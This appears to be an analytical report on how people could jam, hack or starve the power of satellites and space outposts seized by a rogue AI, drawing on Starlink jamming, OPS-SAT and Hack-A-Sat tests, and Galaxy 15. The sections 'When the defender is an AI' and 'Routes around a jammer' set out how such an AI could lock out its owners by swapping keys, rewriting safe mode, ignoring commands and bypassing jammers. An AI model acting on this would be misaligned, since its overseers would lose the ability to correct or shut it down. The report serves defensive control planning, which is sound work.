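It is much less clear how well Iran jammed Starlink during the war. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that service in the region was disrupted by up to 80 per cent between 28 February and 30 April, but it cites no source for that number, which matches the one from January. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Iran passes 1000 hours offline* reported that "military-grade jamming" was blocking the terminals, but it relied on a researcher's remark from January. These reports may just be repeating the earlier figures.

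Indirect evidence suggests that the terminals remained useful. The National's *Smuggling ring funnels Starlink into blacked-out Iran, report says* (2026), citing a BBC investigation, reports that smugglers were still bringing them into the country in May. Possession could by then carry the death penalty, and people would be unlikely to take that risk for equipment that did not work.

Jamming of satellite navigation also affected about 1,100 ships near the Strait of Hormuz, which lost their navigation signals or received false positions. The Space Review considers it highly unlikely that Iran had jammers in space, so the transmitters were almost certainly on the ground. A blockade that relied on GPS interference would endanger ships and aircraft in the same way. It would also achieve little beyond low orbit, because machines on the Moon or an asteroid can find their position by other means.

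### The network owner's controls

The owner of a network can disrupt its use far more than a jammer can. In October 2026, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian governments, Ukrainian drones using the military version of Starlink began losing their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. Western media attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Each Russian jammer could protect a few square kilometres, while a change of settings affected drones across the front, needed no extra equipment and left slower users connected.

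As with KA-SAT, such control fails when the owner does not know who is using the network. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Russian troops SpaceX cut off in February 2026 had obtained their terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iran had used Starlink in attacks on US forces. Its sources described two unauthorised uses that Musk's team had linked to Iran, according to Reuters' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports* (2026). SpaceX denied that Iran had used the service.

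### Jamming a link to the Moon

Suppose an outpost on the Moon is sending data to an antenna on Earth, and someone places a jammer 100 kilometres from that antenna. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, or 3,840 times farther. Squaring that ratio gives the jammer a nearly 15-million-fold advantage, or 72 dB.

The receiving antenna cancels much of that advantage because it points at the Moon. A 10-metre dish at a typical space frequency of about 8 gigahertz boosts signals from straight ahead by around 57 dB and gives almost no boost to signals from the side. If the jammer and the outpost have equal effective power, J/S is about 15 dB, or a factor of 30. This is enough to ruin an unprotected link but not one with 30 dB of spreading gain. Moving the jammer to within 10 kilometres adds 20 dB and defeats that link as well. It also makes it easier to get a clear line to the dish, since a jammer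 100 kilometres away would have to be on an aircraft or a mountain.

People can jam a downlink cheaply if they know where the receiving antenna is. The distance advantage of a jammer 100 kilometres from the antenna grows to about 130 dB when the transmitter is an asteroid outpost 300 million kilometres away. The outpost's signals would be so weak that the AI would need very large dishes on Earth to receive much data, and the owners of the few that exist could switch them off.

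On the uplink, by contrast, the AI's transmitter and a jammer on Earth are almost equally far from the Moon, so distance barely matters and the jammer has to exceed the sender's effective power multiplied by the spreading gain. A sender that puts 100 watts through a five-metre dish with a gain of 50 dB has an effective power of 10 megawatts. With 30 dB of spreading gain, the jammer needs 1,000 times as much, or 10 gigawatts. A 10-kilowatt transmitter with a dish about 17 metres across would just reach that.

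NASA's 34-metre deep-space antennas, with transmitters of about 20 kilowatts, could exceed it several times over. Governments could therefore jam a modest uplink to the Moon, at least from a few sites. To jam it continuously, they would need about three well-spaced stations, because the Moon is above the horizon for only about half of each day at any one place. The jamming would probably fail if the AI had taken over an equally large antenna and used the same spreading gain.

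A larger antenna would also help the outpost resist jamming. Earth is about two degrees wide as seen from the Moon, and a one-metre dish there has a beam about three degrees wide at these frequencies. It would receive a jammer anywhere on the visible Earth as well as it received the AI's transmitter. A 10-metre dish's beam would cover a spot on Earth about 2,000 kilometres across, so it could exclude jammers on other continents.

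Spreading lowers the data rate, which helps the defenders. In a channel 10 megahertz wide, 30 dB of spreading gain leaves only about 10 kilobits per second. At that rate, a command of a thousand characters would still take less than a second to send, but a terabyte of software would take about 25 years. Even if jamming failed to block commands, it could keep the outpost from receiving new AI models or large software updates for as long as it forced the AI to use this much spreading.

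### Routes around a jammer

A satellite network can get around a local blackout if it can reach one working ground antenna elsewhere. Iran controlled nearly all the cables that carried its internet traffic, but Starlink passed data to ground stations outside the country. Stepanets explains that most of the satellites exchange data by laser, so if the network loses one ground station, it sends the traffic through another. An AI with computing satellites in low orbit could reroute its traffic in the same way. A satellite 550 kilometres up is in view of only about 4 per cent of Earth's surface at a time and soon moves on, so jammers in one country would interrupt its contact with the ground for minutes. If it had laser links, it could still receive data through any linked satellite passing over a working antenna.

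A laser link also has no radio signal for a jammer to overpower. A beam from a 10-centimetre telescope on the Moon would be only several kilometres wide when it reached Earth. Clouds could block the beam, so the AI would need telescopes in several places or a relay satellite above the weather. SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026) reports that Kepler Communications has raised $430 million for a fleet of such laser relays. As long as people control the relays, they can refuse the AI's traffic, much as SpaceX disconnected Russian troops. If the AI has its own relays, people would have to find and close the ground stations or telescopes one by one.

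That search would be easier in some ways than Iran's. Iranians could hide a terminal on a roof, whereas a five-metre dish that follows the Moon is hard to disguise. But a laser telescope is much smaller, and a rogue AI might need only a few working sites anywhere in the world. The blackout would fail if even one state refused to search its territory or searched it badly.

The jammers would also have to keep running. In Ukraine, a jammer's effect ended as soon as a drone destroyed it, and its signal helped to reveal its location. Samuel Bendett, of the American research organisation CNA, calls the Russian system a "powerful beacon". *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (Murrian, Narula and colleagues, 2020) showed that satellites in low orbit can also locate such transmitters. An AI with suitable receivers in orbit could therefore find the jammers, although it would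 still need some means of attacking them. Interference can last for a long time if nobody attacks its source. The same paper describes a powerful source in Syria that had been active since 2017. A blockade run from secure territory might last for years if governments were willing to pay for it and to defend the legality of the interference.

Even perfect jamming would leave an AI on board the outpost running, so governments would do best to jam the uplink and leave the downlink clear to monitor what the outpost transmits. They would have to pause the jamming to send their own commands on the same frequency, and the AI's transmitters on Earth could use the same pause. A satellite operator can also use a strong signal to try to force a satellite's payload to shut down, as Intelsat once did with the unresponsive Galaxy 15.

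## Test intrusions into spacecraft

Jamming can keep commands from reaching an outpost, but to take control of it, people would have to get its computers to accept their commands. Little can be learned about this from known real attacks, so most of the evidence comes from tests that satellite owners invited, especially a 2023 exercise on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite.

### How a command reaches the flight computer

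A spacecraft's command receiver turns the radio signal from Earth into data. The spacecraft then authenticates the command by checking that the sender holds the right secret key, and the flight computer carries it out. The flight computer runs the bus, the systems that keep the spacecraft going, such as power, orientation and thrusters. Cameras, or the AI chips of a data-centre satellite, belong to the payload, which often has its own computer. Engineers try to separate the bus and payload so that a payload fault can't disable the whole spacecraft. Whoever controls the flight computer also controls the payload, but control of the payload should not give control of the flight computer.

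Encryption hides what a command contains, while authentication shows who sent it. The sender uses the key K to compute a short tag t from the message m and a counter n:

    t = MAC(K, n, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender calculates from a command, a counter and a secret key. The spacecraft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the tags differ. The counter prevents anyone from recording a valid command and resending it later. A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a million a second would take around 10²⁵ years. Intruders therefore steal keys or look for mistakes in the software around the check.

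Operators can also change the software by sending a new program over the radio, storing it in the spacecraft's memory and restarting the computer. On a carefully designed spacecraft, the computer checks the program's digital signature before running it. If something goes badly wrong, most spacecraft enter safe mode, in which the computer turns off nonessential equipment, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth.

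### The OPS-SAT exercise

OPS-SAT was about 30 centimetres tall and carried an experimental computer ten times more powerful than those on ESA's other spacecraft at the time, according to ESA's *OPS-SAT*. Outside teams could use it to test software that was too risky for ordinary satellites. CYSEC, the Swiss security company that organised the exercise, wanted to show space engineers how hackers think, according to its *World's first in-orbit cybersecurity demonstration at CYSAT* (2023). Four researchers from the French defence company Thales took part.

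The Thales team started with a great deal of help. They had an experimenter's ordinary access rights, so they did not need to steal a key or get past the command receiver. ESA also gave them information about the satellite's inner workings and let them rehearse on an identical copy at its control centre in Germany (ESA 2023). They uploaded a program that looked harmless but introduced a weakness, which they later used to reach a layer of software that is normally closed to experimenters. *Analysis of Thales' Successful Compromise of ESA OPS-SAT Experiment*, by Space ISAC, an industry group that shares information about threats to space systems, traces the entry to a flaw in how the experiment software unpacked data.

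From there the team replaced a picture taken by the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. It could also hide chosen areas in the images. The text of Thales's announcement describes control of the system that manages the payload's GPS, camera and attitude (orientation) control, which is narrower than the control of the satellite claimed in the headline. OPS-SAT had a separate, finer attitude control system in its payload, so the team could probably turn the satellite without taking over the flight computer. Neither ESA nor Thales describes a takeover of that computer, although Space ISAC writes more loosely of disruption to the flight software.

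The exercise proved that intruders could falsify the data the satellite sent to Earth, but it is unclear whether or how soon an unsuspecting operator would have noticed. Thales reports that its team concealed its activity to avoid detection by ESA, but ESA knew in advance what would happen and supervised the test. Neither has described what appeared on the controllers' screens. Readings from a compromised spacecraft are poor evidence in any case. In separate research with NASA's satellite simulator, a malicious program hidden in a supplier's component produced false data with the right format and timing, and the ground station accepted them as real.

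Recovery was straightforward. The intruders had worked entirely in the satellite's random access memory, which loses its contents on a reset, so ESA reset the satellite and returned its software to an earlier, safe state. ESA had kept its own access throughout, and it then fixed the vulnerability. Recovery depended on the intruders leaving alone the permanent memory, the flight computer and ESA's command link, all of which a rogue AI would have every reason to attack first.

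ESA also stressed that OPS-SAT was unusual because none of its other satellites let outsiders run their own software on board. But a data-centre satellite that sells computing time does let them, so people could try to get into a rogue AI's satellites as customers. They would still have to break out of the part of the system meant for customers. *Didelot Maurice-Michel Hacked a Satellite* describes how an independent researcher did this on OPS-SAT's payload, through flaws that ESA has since fixed.

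### Weaknesses in other satellites

Security researchers in Germany obtained the onboard software of OPS-SAT and two other satellites after long negotiations with the developers, and published an analysis of it in 2023. The other two were ESTCube-1, a one-kilogram Estonian university satellite that had retired in 2015, and Flying Laptop, a larger research satellite that the University of Stuttgart developed with Airbus. The researchers found 13 flaws. They tested attacks only in the laboratory, where they rebuilt ESTCube-1's flight computer from the same parts and wrote a program that imitated OPS-SAT's, and they gained full control of both. For Flying Laptop they could only study the code.

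ESTCube-1 had no encryption or authentication, so anyone with a suitable ground station could have commanded it while it was operating. A basic station cost less than $10,000. One of OPS-SAT's radios came with both protections, but the developers had left them switched off. Flying Laptop decrypted its commands without authenticating them, which might have let an intruder alter or replay valid commands.

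The group also found that OPS-SAT's flight computer treated commands from the payload computer like commands from the ground, and that someone could replace the flight software without further authentication. An intruder who started in the payload, as the Thales team did, might therefore have taken over the bus. The group found no connection between payload and bus on Flying Laptop, so an intruder could not have taken this route there. A data-centre satellite built that way would be much harder to take over through a customer's access.

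The researchers also surveyed 19 European satellite developers, who gave details of 17 satellites. Nine had some protection against outside commands and three had none. For the other five, the developers did not know or would not answer. Five relied on keeping their communication format secret, and the same number used encryption. Only two respondents reported any attempt to break into their own system as a test. The sample was small and probably leaned towards small satellites, so it is weak evidence about large commercial or military ones.

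Newer studies have found similar problems. In *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues audited the code of three American university satellites and found flaws in all of them that an attacker on the ground could exploit. *SatBleed* (2026) found severe flaws in ready-made communication modules from several manufacturers. These modules matter because the rest of the satellite usually trusts whatever comes through them. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues, 2026) provides broader but weaker evidence. It scanned 126 public collections of code and found widespread but uneven problems, but did not establish that anyone could use them against a particular mission.

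Olchawa and Starcik (2025), of the company VisionSpace, examined both ends of the command link. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, they listed seven flaws, four of them critical, in OpenC3 Cosmos, an open-source program for controlling spacecraft from the ground. They found five more in Yamcs, a similar program. Thomson, who covered the talk for The Register, describes a simulation in which they fired a satellite's thrusters and changed its orbit, but the change did not immediately appear on the controller's screen. Radar would still have revealed it, because radar can measure an orbit without needing data from the satellite.

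According to the trade outlet N2K, their list also included NASA's core Flight System, which runs on board many spacecraft, and CryptoLib, which protects the link to them. The vulnerability database Vulners lists a 2025 flaw in CryptoLib that could let someone make the program run unintended instructions. The developers fixed it in version 1.4.2, but the fix only protects spacecraft whose operators install it.

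### Hacking through short contacts

The US military has let hackers attack a real satellite over a real radio link. In August 2023, five teams from a qualifying round with 728 entrants competed in the final of the Hack-A-Sat contest at a conference in Las Vegas. Their target was Moonlighter, a toaster-sized satellite. It had no propulsion, as a safety measure, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Earlier contests had used simulated satellites (*These 3 teams just hacked a US Air Force satellite in space*). Seven of the nine challenges involved hacking Moonlighter, and an Italian team won (*Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest*, Breaking Defense, 2023).

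Because Moonlighter was built as a target, the contest cannot show how vulnerable working satellites are, but it is more informative about how quickly an attack can proceed. The teams could reach the satellite only when it passed over one of four ground stations. They had to schedule their actions in advance and wait for another pass to learn whether these had worked, according to *Moonlighter Is the First Ever Space-Based Capture the Flag Target*. Hack-A-Sat's organisers chose five finalists partly because there were too few passes for more.

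Space War reported that the OPS-SAT teams had contacts of only six minutes. If each of four stations got four such contacts a day, an attacker would be connected for 96 minutes, or about 7 per cent of the time. Between contacts, an AI on board could study the last attempt and repair the flaws it had exploited. More stations or a route through another satellite's laser link would shorten these gaps. An outpost on the near side of the Moon would have hardly any, because three well-spaced stations on Earth can reach it almost continuously.

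Reports of older, hostile intrusions add little. In 1998 the German-American X-ray telescope ROSAT turned towards the Sun, which damaged a detector. A NASA investigator later linked the accident to a computer break-in at one of the agency's centres, but ROSAT's steering equipment was already failing and the link remains unproven. In 2011 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported interference with two American Earth observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra, in 2007 and 2008. The incidents lasted from two minutes to twelve or more. The commission stated that the intruder completed every step needed to command Terra but sent no commands. China denied involvement.

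### When the defender is an AI

In all these tests, the defenders were slow or had agreed to let the attack succeed. A capable AI in control of a satellite could replace the command keys, so that the operators' keys stopped working. It could change the update path to accept only programs that it had signed, and overwrite the backup copies of the old software. It would also have to rewrite safe mode, which otherwise waits for instructions from Earth. Finally, it could set the flight computer to ignore the command receiver, so that even valid commands from the owner would have no effect.

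All of this could happen quickly. A new key is a few dozen bytes, and an AI on board can rewrite the satellite's memory without waiting for a ground station. ESTCube-1's team, by contrast, expected to need several days to a week to upload new flight software over the satellite's slow radio. If the operators notice a takeover only after a day of strange readings, they may already be locked out.

An AI that runs on Earth cannot refuse all outside commands, because it controls its satellites by radio. It can change the cryptographic keys, but the satellites must still accept commands. An AI on board can refuse them all, but anything it still wants from outside, such as customers' programs, is a possible way in. By refusing commands, it also gives up outside help. If it makes a mistake in the flight software and the computer freezes, no one can send a correction. Human operators guard against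 this by testing changes on a copy of the spacecraft on the ground. An AI with a thousand identical satellites could try each change on one of them first, but an AI with a single lunar factory would have no spare to test on.

Some hardware is also beyond the control of software. ESTCube-1 had a separate antenna that listened for an emergency reset signal. If a satellite had a similar circuit that the main computer could not disable, and restarted from permanent memory that nobody could rewrite, a reset would restore the original software and the owners' keys. People would then have a short time to act before the AI, if it survived on the payload computer, took over again. The builders would have to include the circuit before launch. An AI on a computing satellite would have no means of physically removing it, but an AI in control of a factory could use the factory's repair robots to do so.

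### Seized hardware and hardware the AI designed

People know most about satellites they built themselves. When an AI seizes one, its owners have the drawings, the source code and often an exact copy on the ground, where they can test an attack before using it, as the Thales team did. They also have working keys for a short time, until the AI changes them. Their knowledge of the design remains useful after that, because the AI cannot replace the processor or the radio. In a large fleet of identical satellites, a single flaw would make all of them vulnerable until the AI repaired it. If the AI could reach the fleet by laser, it could probably repair most of the satellites within hours.

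People would start with almost no knowledge of hardware that the AI designed. Even the German researchers, who had the software, struggled with unusual processors and missing documentation. The 17 satellites in their survey used eight types of instruction set, the basic language of a processor. An attacker without the software would have to send guesses to a machine that might never reply. An AI could make attacks harder by writing different software for each satellite, so that a flaw in one could not be used against another.

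The defenders' best chance would then be to get hold of a specimen, perhaps from a factory or supplier on Earth or from intercepted cargo. The AI's designs would probably not be entirely new, at least at first, since it might save time by reusing the software that came with imported radios and processors. The German group found a serious flaw in a file-storage library that was used in about 75 spacecraft and had last been changed in 2014. The AI would inherit problems like this if it bought ready-made modules without checking them, although a careful AI would check and would have good tools for doing so.

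### Finding flaws and proving their absence

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that its Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these serious ones. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical. People with a copy of a rogue AI's software could use such a model to search it for flaws. The AI could search its own software and its opponents' ground stations in the same way.

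Search alone would probably favour the attackers for a while, since they need only one usable flaw. Suppose n flaws remain and the attackers have a chance p of finding each of them in the time available, independently of the others. Their chance of finding at least one is

    1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent and 50 flaws left, this comes to 92 per cent. With two left, it falls to 10 per cent. The attackers could raise p by running far more AI models on Earth than a small outpost could power. The defender has to get n close to zero, and mathematical proof is the most promising way to do that.

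Formal verification proves that a program has a given property for every input in a stated set, whereas a test checks only some inputs. The proof is about a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. This method used to be too slow for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system core.

The cost has dropped sharply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller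 than 64 megabytes. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) announced a proof of the complete behaviour of a program on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

An AI can produce such proofs without being reliable itself. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is wrong, so an AI that makes an error only has to try again. Writing proofs can also reveal bugs that a search misses. Engineers at Category Labs found bugs in their blockchain software this way after a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked them.

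This looks worthwhile for a rogue AI. The German group found memory errors in all three satellites it examined, and Claude's proofs rule out that kind of flaw. The software that receives and checks commands can also be fairly small. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) cites a paper describing work on moving NASA's core Flight System onto seL4. An AI that wrote its own flight software, kept it short and proved it correct could leave attackers very few flaws to find, however many models they ran.

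A proof is still only as good as P, X and M. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right property and modelling the system accurately. A satellite that accepts commands from any sender could still satisfy a proof that it never crashes. Radiation can flip a bit in memory and leave the machine in a state that the model does not include. Proofs of this kind cover conventional code, but they do not establish what a large AI model will do after reading a misleading message, so an AI that receives messages from Earth could still be deceived.

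For these reasons, people have the best chance of breaking in during the first hours or days after an AI seizes satellites that they designed, while old keys, unrepaired flaws and human-written software remain. No test has measured how long these weaknesses would last. The chances get worse as the AI replaces the software, and they are poor against a system it has designed, verified and closed to outside commands. Even that system could be vulnerable through its chips, because a proof about software assumes that the processor works as specified. A young outpost would still be getting its processors from factories on Earth, where people could tamper with them.

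## Galaxy 15, a satellite that ignored commands until its power ran out

Galaxy 15, a television satellite, stopped responding to commands from its owner, Intelsat, on 5 April 2010. It went on relaying signals for more than eight months, until it could no longer hold its orientation and its battery ran flat. An AI that set its satellite to ignore the command receiver would deliberately create roughly the state that Galaxy 15 reached by accident. Nobody was attacking or defending Galaxy 15, so the case is a fairly clean test of what a satellite does once people can no longer command it.

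### Eight months without commands

Galaxy 15 orbited about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. Its 24 transponders received signals from the ground, amplified them and sent them back down, mostly for North American broadcasters. After the failure, its antennas still faced Earth and its solar panels the Sun. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) explains that Intelsat had lost the ability to manoeuvre the satellite, so it began to drift east past others. Intelsat did not consider this very serious at first, because customers still had service and a spare satellite was on its way.

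However, the transponders could also pick up and repeat signals meant for any satellite that Galaxy 15 passed. In nearly four weeks, Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, or about one every 12 to 16 seconds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*. None worked. On 3 May the company sent much stronger signals for about 30 minutes, trying to make the power system malfunction and force the transponders off. The attempt had to be short because such signals could endanger other spacecraft, according to *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* (Choi, 2010). It failed, and Galaxy 15 was soon too close to its first neighbour for Intelsat to try again.

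Intelsat and its competitors then rerouted traffic during 15 flybys by the drifting satellite. The damage was slight. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) mentions a possible interruption to a US weather-data feed, and air traffic over Alaska lost a navigation aid that Galaxy 15 carried. Intelsat told SpaceNews that the episode had perhaps cost it less than $1 million.

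Engineers knew that Galaxy 15 would eventually lose power, but not when. A satellite like this holds its orientation with reaction wheels, which absorb small twisting forces, such as the pressure of sunlight on the panels, by spinning faster. Operators normally use thrusters to slow the wheels. Without that, the wheels reach their top speed, the satellite can no longer hold its orientation and the panels turn away from the Sun. Intelsat expected this by late August or early September, but Clark (2010), in *Galaxy 15 'zombiesat' still alive after expected off date*, reported in mid-September that it had not happened. Time in Earth's shadow that autumn further slowed the build-up of wheel speed, according to Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010).

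Galaxy 15 lost its lock on Earth on 17 December. When its battery fell to 20 per cent, the transponders switched off automatically. About 12 hours later the satellite found Earth again, and from then on pointed at it for roughly half of each day. Tobias Nassif, Intelsat's head of satellite operations, told SpaceNews on 22 December that a complete shutdown was probably weeks away. It came the next day, after the satellite had been out of control for 262 days. The battery drained fully, the command unit reset and the satellite soon began to accept commands, according to Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*.

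### The cause, and a timer

In January 2011, while a review board was still finishing its report, Nassif said that static electricity had built up and discharged, corrupting software in the unit that handles commands. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) reports that the board had narrowed the explanation to two possibilities, both of this kind. The investigators ruled out a hardware failure because the satellite worked again after a reset.

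They also ruled out solar activity, which is harder to accept. USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* names a series of solar and magnetic disturbances as the probable cause. Loto'aniu (2015), in *Possible current sheet flapping motion and periodic particle flux enhancements*, describes a burst of energetic particles around the satellite at the time. The accounts agree on what the charge did and disagree only about where it came from. Even this partial explanation took months, and The Space Review warned in May 2010 that such uncertainty could raise tensions if a state assumed that someone had attacked its satellite.

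Intelsat and the satellite's builder, Orbital Sciences, wrote three software patches that, among other changes, made the transponders switch off if the satellite received no commands for 21 days. Galaxy 15 stopped responding again on 10 August 2022 and, apart from a brief recovery on 14 August, stayed unresponsive. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) reports that the transponders shut down automatically on 31 August, 21 days after the first loss of contact. Intelsat, however, told Via Satellite (2022) that its engineers had shut them down. A late command may have got through, but the shutdown date is consistent with the 21-day timer.

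With a timer of this kind, cutting the link eventually stops the payload. If computing satellites carried one that only the owner's signed commands could restart, their chips would switch off after three weeks without a command, whether because jamming succeeded or because the owner sent nothing. Galaxy 15's timer was software, which an AI might delete, so builders would need to make the timer a separate circuit, like an emergency reset.

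### How spacecraft power works

A solar-powered spacecraft has to collect enough energy in sunlight to run its equipment and recharge its battery for the next period of darkness:

    P_a × t_s ≥ P_l × t_s + (P_l × t_d) / η

P_a is the power from the solar arrays, and P_l is the load, the power the equipment draws. The spacecraft spends time t_s in sunlight and t_d in the dark, and η is the fraction of the battery's input energy that comes back out. A satellite 550 kilometres up circles Earth in about 96 minutes and can spend up to 36 of them in shadow. If η is 0.9, a steady load of 1 kilowatt needs about 1.7 kilowatts from the arrays in sunlight and 0.6 kilowatt-hours from the battery per orbit.

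The arrays also have to face the Sun. Their output falls with the cosine of the angle they are turned away from it, so an array turned 60 degrees away gives half its power and one turned edge-on gives none. Once the arrays stop producing power, the spacecraft can run for a time equal to the energy in its battery divided by the power it uses. With 2 kilowatt-hours stored, it can run for two hours at 1 kilowatt or 20 hours at 100 watts. Spacecraft therefore switch off less important equipment as the battery runs down. Galaxy 15 switched off its transponders but kept sending basic data about its condition.

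Data-centre satellites in nearly constant sunlight would have little reason to carry large batteries. If their arrays turned away from the Sun, they could run their AI chips for only a short time. With the chips off, the satellites could last much longer, because the chips would use most of the power.

### Ways to upset the balance

A spacecraft can be lost within a day if its solar arrays point the wrong way. NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon, the day after its launch in February 2025. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) found a sign error in a value that safe mode, the routine meant to protect the probe, used to aim the solar arrays. The error pointed the arrays 180 degrees away from the Sun, according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026). The board thought that controllers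 could have recovered from any single fault given enough time, but badly set protective software kept reacting to faults that did not exist, and the power system reset itself repeatedly.

Mars Global Surveyor, which had worked for ten years, failed because it stopped charging a battery. In June 2006 its operators wrote a routine update to the wrong place in its memory. The mistake had no visible effect until 2 November, when an ordinary command drove a solar array against its mechanical stop. In response, the spacecraft turned so that one battery was in direct sunlight. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the software treated the hot battery as overcharged and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both were flat within about 12 hours. The memory error had also turned the main antenna away from Earth, so controllers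 could not see what was happening.

An intruder could also leave equipment running when it should be off. Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of possible attacks on spacecraft, describes changes to the settings that govern power use and to the spacecraft's estimate of its remaining energy. These changes could drain the battery, wear it out or repeatedly force the spacecraft into safe mode.

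All these routes go through the software. NASA's contractors had full access to the spacecraft when they made their mistakes, and an intruder would need to get past the keys and checks that protect the flight computer to gain similar access. But that access could be brief. Mars Global Surveyor carried the fatal values for five months before they did any damage, so people who still had working keys in the first hours of a takeover could make a change that took effect after the AI had locked them out. A careful AI would look for such changes by comparing its memory with a clean copy. It would also have to make repairs carefully, since Mars Global Surveyor's operators made their mistake while correcting a trivial mismatch that a memory check had revealed.

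ESA lists one attack that is a partial exception, because it doesn't require control of the flight computer. The attacker sends a satellite more data than it expects, and processing the data uses up its energy. A satellite that sells computing time is exposed to this because it has to accept outside work, but its owner can refuse the work, and a well-designed satellite should be able to run at full load in sunlight anyway. Intelsat similarly tried to upset Galaxy 15's power from outside with its burst of strong signals, but this did not work.

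### What comes back after a power loss

An AI on board stops running when the spacecraft loses all power. Whether the spacecraft recovers is largely a matter of luck. Before Galaxy 15 lost power, officials saw only a small chance of restarting it. NASA listened for Lunar Trailblazer until July 2025 and never heard from it. The Earth observation satellite ADEOS-II had a power system failure in 2003, probably after a similar static discharge. NASA calls that mission a total loss.

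Intelsat regained control after the reset only because the satellite restarted with sound software. If an AI had rewritten the permanent memory, the same reset could have restarted the AI as soon as sunlight returned.

An AI would also be much less likely to run out of power in this way. Galaxy 15 had plenty of fuel left, but nobody could order its thrusters to slow the wheels. An AI on board could give that order itself, or in low orbit it could often use magnetic coils, which push against Earth's magnetic field and need no propellant. The satellite's hardware could keep working for years, so Galaxy 15's 262 days don't show how long a satellite under an AI's control would last.

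### The lunar night

On most of the Moon, darkness lasts about 354 hours at a time. A machine that draws 1 kilowatt throughout needs 354 kilowatt-hours, and a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram would have to weigh about 1.8 tonnes to supply it. The mass depends almost entirely on how long the dark lasts:

| Location | Longest darkness assumed | Battery for a 1-kilowatt load |
|---|---|---|
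| Low Earth orbit | 36 minutes | 3 kg |
| Asteroid that rotates every 6 hours | 3 hours | 15 kg |
| High ridge near a lunar pole | 3 days | 360 kg |
| Most of the Moon | 354 hours | 1,770 kg |

These figures assume that the battery can drain completely. If only 80 per cent of its charge is usable, the last figure rises to 2.2 tonnes. A factory that drew 100 kilowatts all night would need at least 177 tonnes of batteries, which would be hard to land on the Moon under a blockade.

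The AI could instead stop work at dusk. Keeping a computer and some heaters running on 50 watts would take only about 90 kilograms of battery, if that much power is enough to protect the equipment from temperatures near minus 170 degrees Celsius. The AI would lose about half its production time and take longer to start making its own parts, but the outpost would survive. A fault would be most dangerous shortly before sunset. If the solar array pointed the wrong way for two days around noon, the outpost would still have time to recharge, but the same fault at dusk could leave it entering the two-week night with a half-empty battery.

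A site in near-constant sunlight removes most of this difficulty. At the lunar poles the Sun stays close to the horizon, and a few high ridges are lit for most of the year, with dark spells that last days rather than weeks. Tall panels that turn with the Sun could power a factory there. These sites are few and well mapped, so people would know where to look for an outpost. But they could not rely on a long night to cut its power.

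Nuclear power does not depend on sunlight. A reactor works through the night and has no solar arrays to point, though software still controls it and a false alarm could shut it down. Small generators that run on the heat of decaying plutonium are simpler and last for decades, but a typical one gives only about 100 watts, enough to keep a dormant outpost warm but not to run a furnace. A young outpost would have to import either kind, and few countries can make the fuel. Governments could refuse to supply or launch the fuel, but a reactor already running on the Moon might need nothing more from Earth for years.

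### Power as a separate target

An attacker who can turn an outpost's solar arrays away from the Sun can usually also erase its memory or take over its controls, so once the outpost is running, attacking its power supply often adds little.

It adds most when different parties control different parts of the satellite. On many satellites the flight computer decides whether the payload gets electricity. If an AI runs on the payload's chips but has not captured the flight computer, the owners can switch the chips off without finding a flaw in the AI's software. An AI that rented computing time in orbit would be in that position, and so would one that had broken into only the payload. If the AI had built the satellite itself, an outsider who got into the flight computer could do the same. An AI would therefore have good reason to seize the flight computer early.

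Otherwise, people can attack the power supply separately only by withholding solar arrays, batteries and reactors or tampering with them before launch. Batteries wear out and nobody yet makes them in orbit, so people would have another chance to withhold or tamper with them when the outpost needed replacements. A satellite in low orbit that passes through Earth's shadow on every lap charges and discharges its battery about 5,500 times a year.

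## The OneWeb satellites Russia refused to launch

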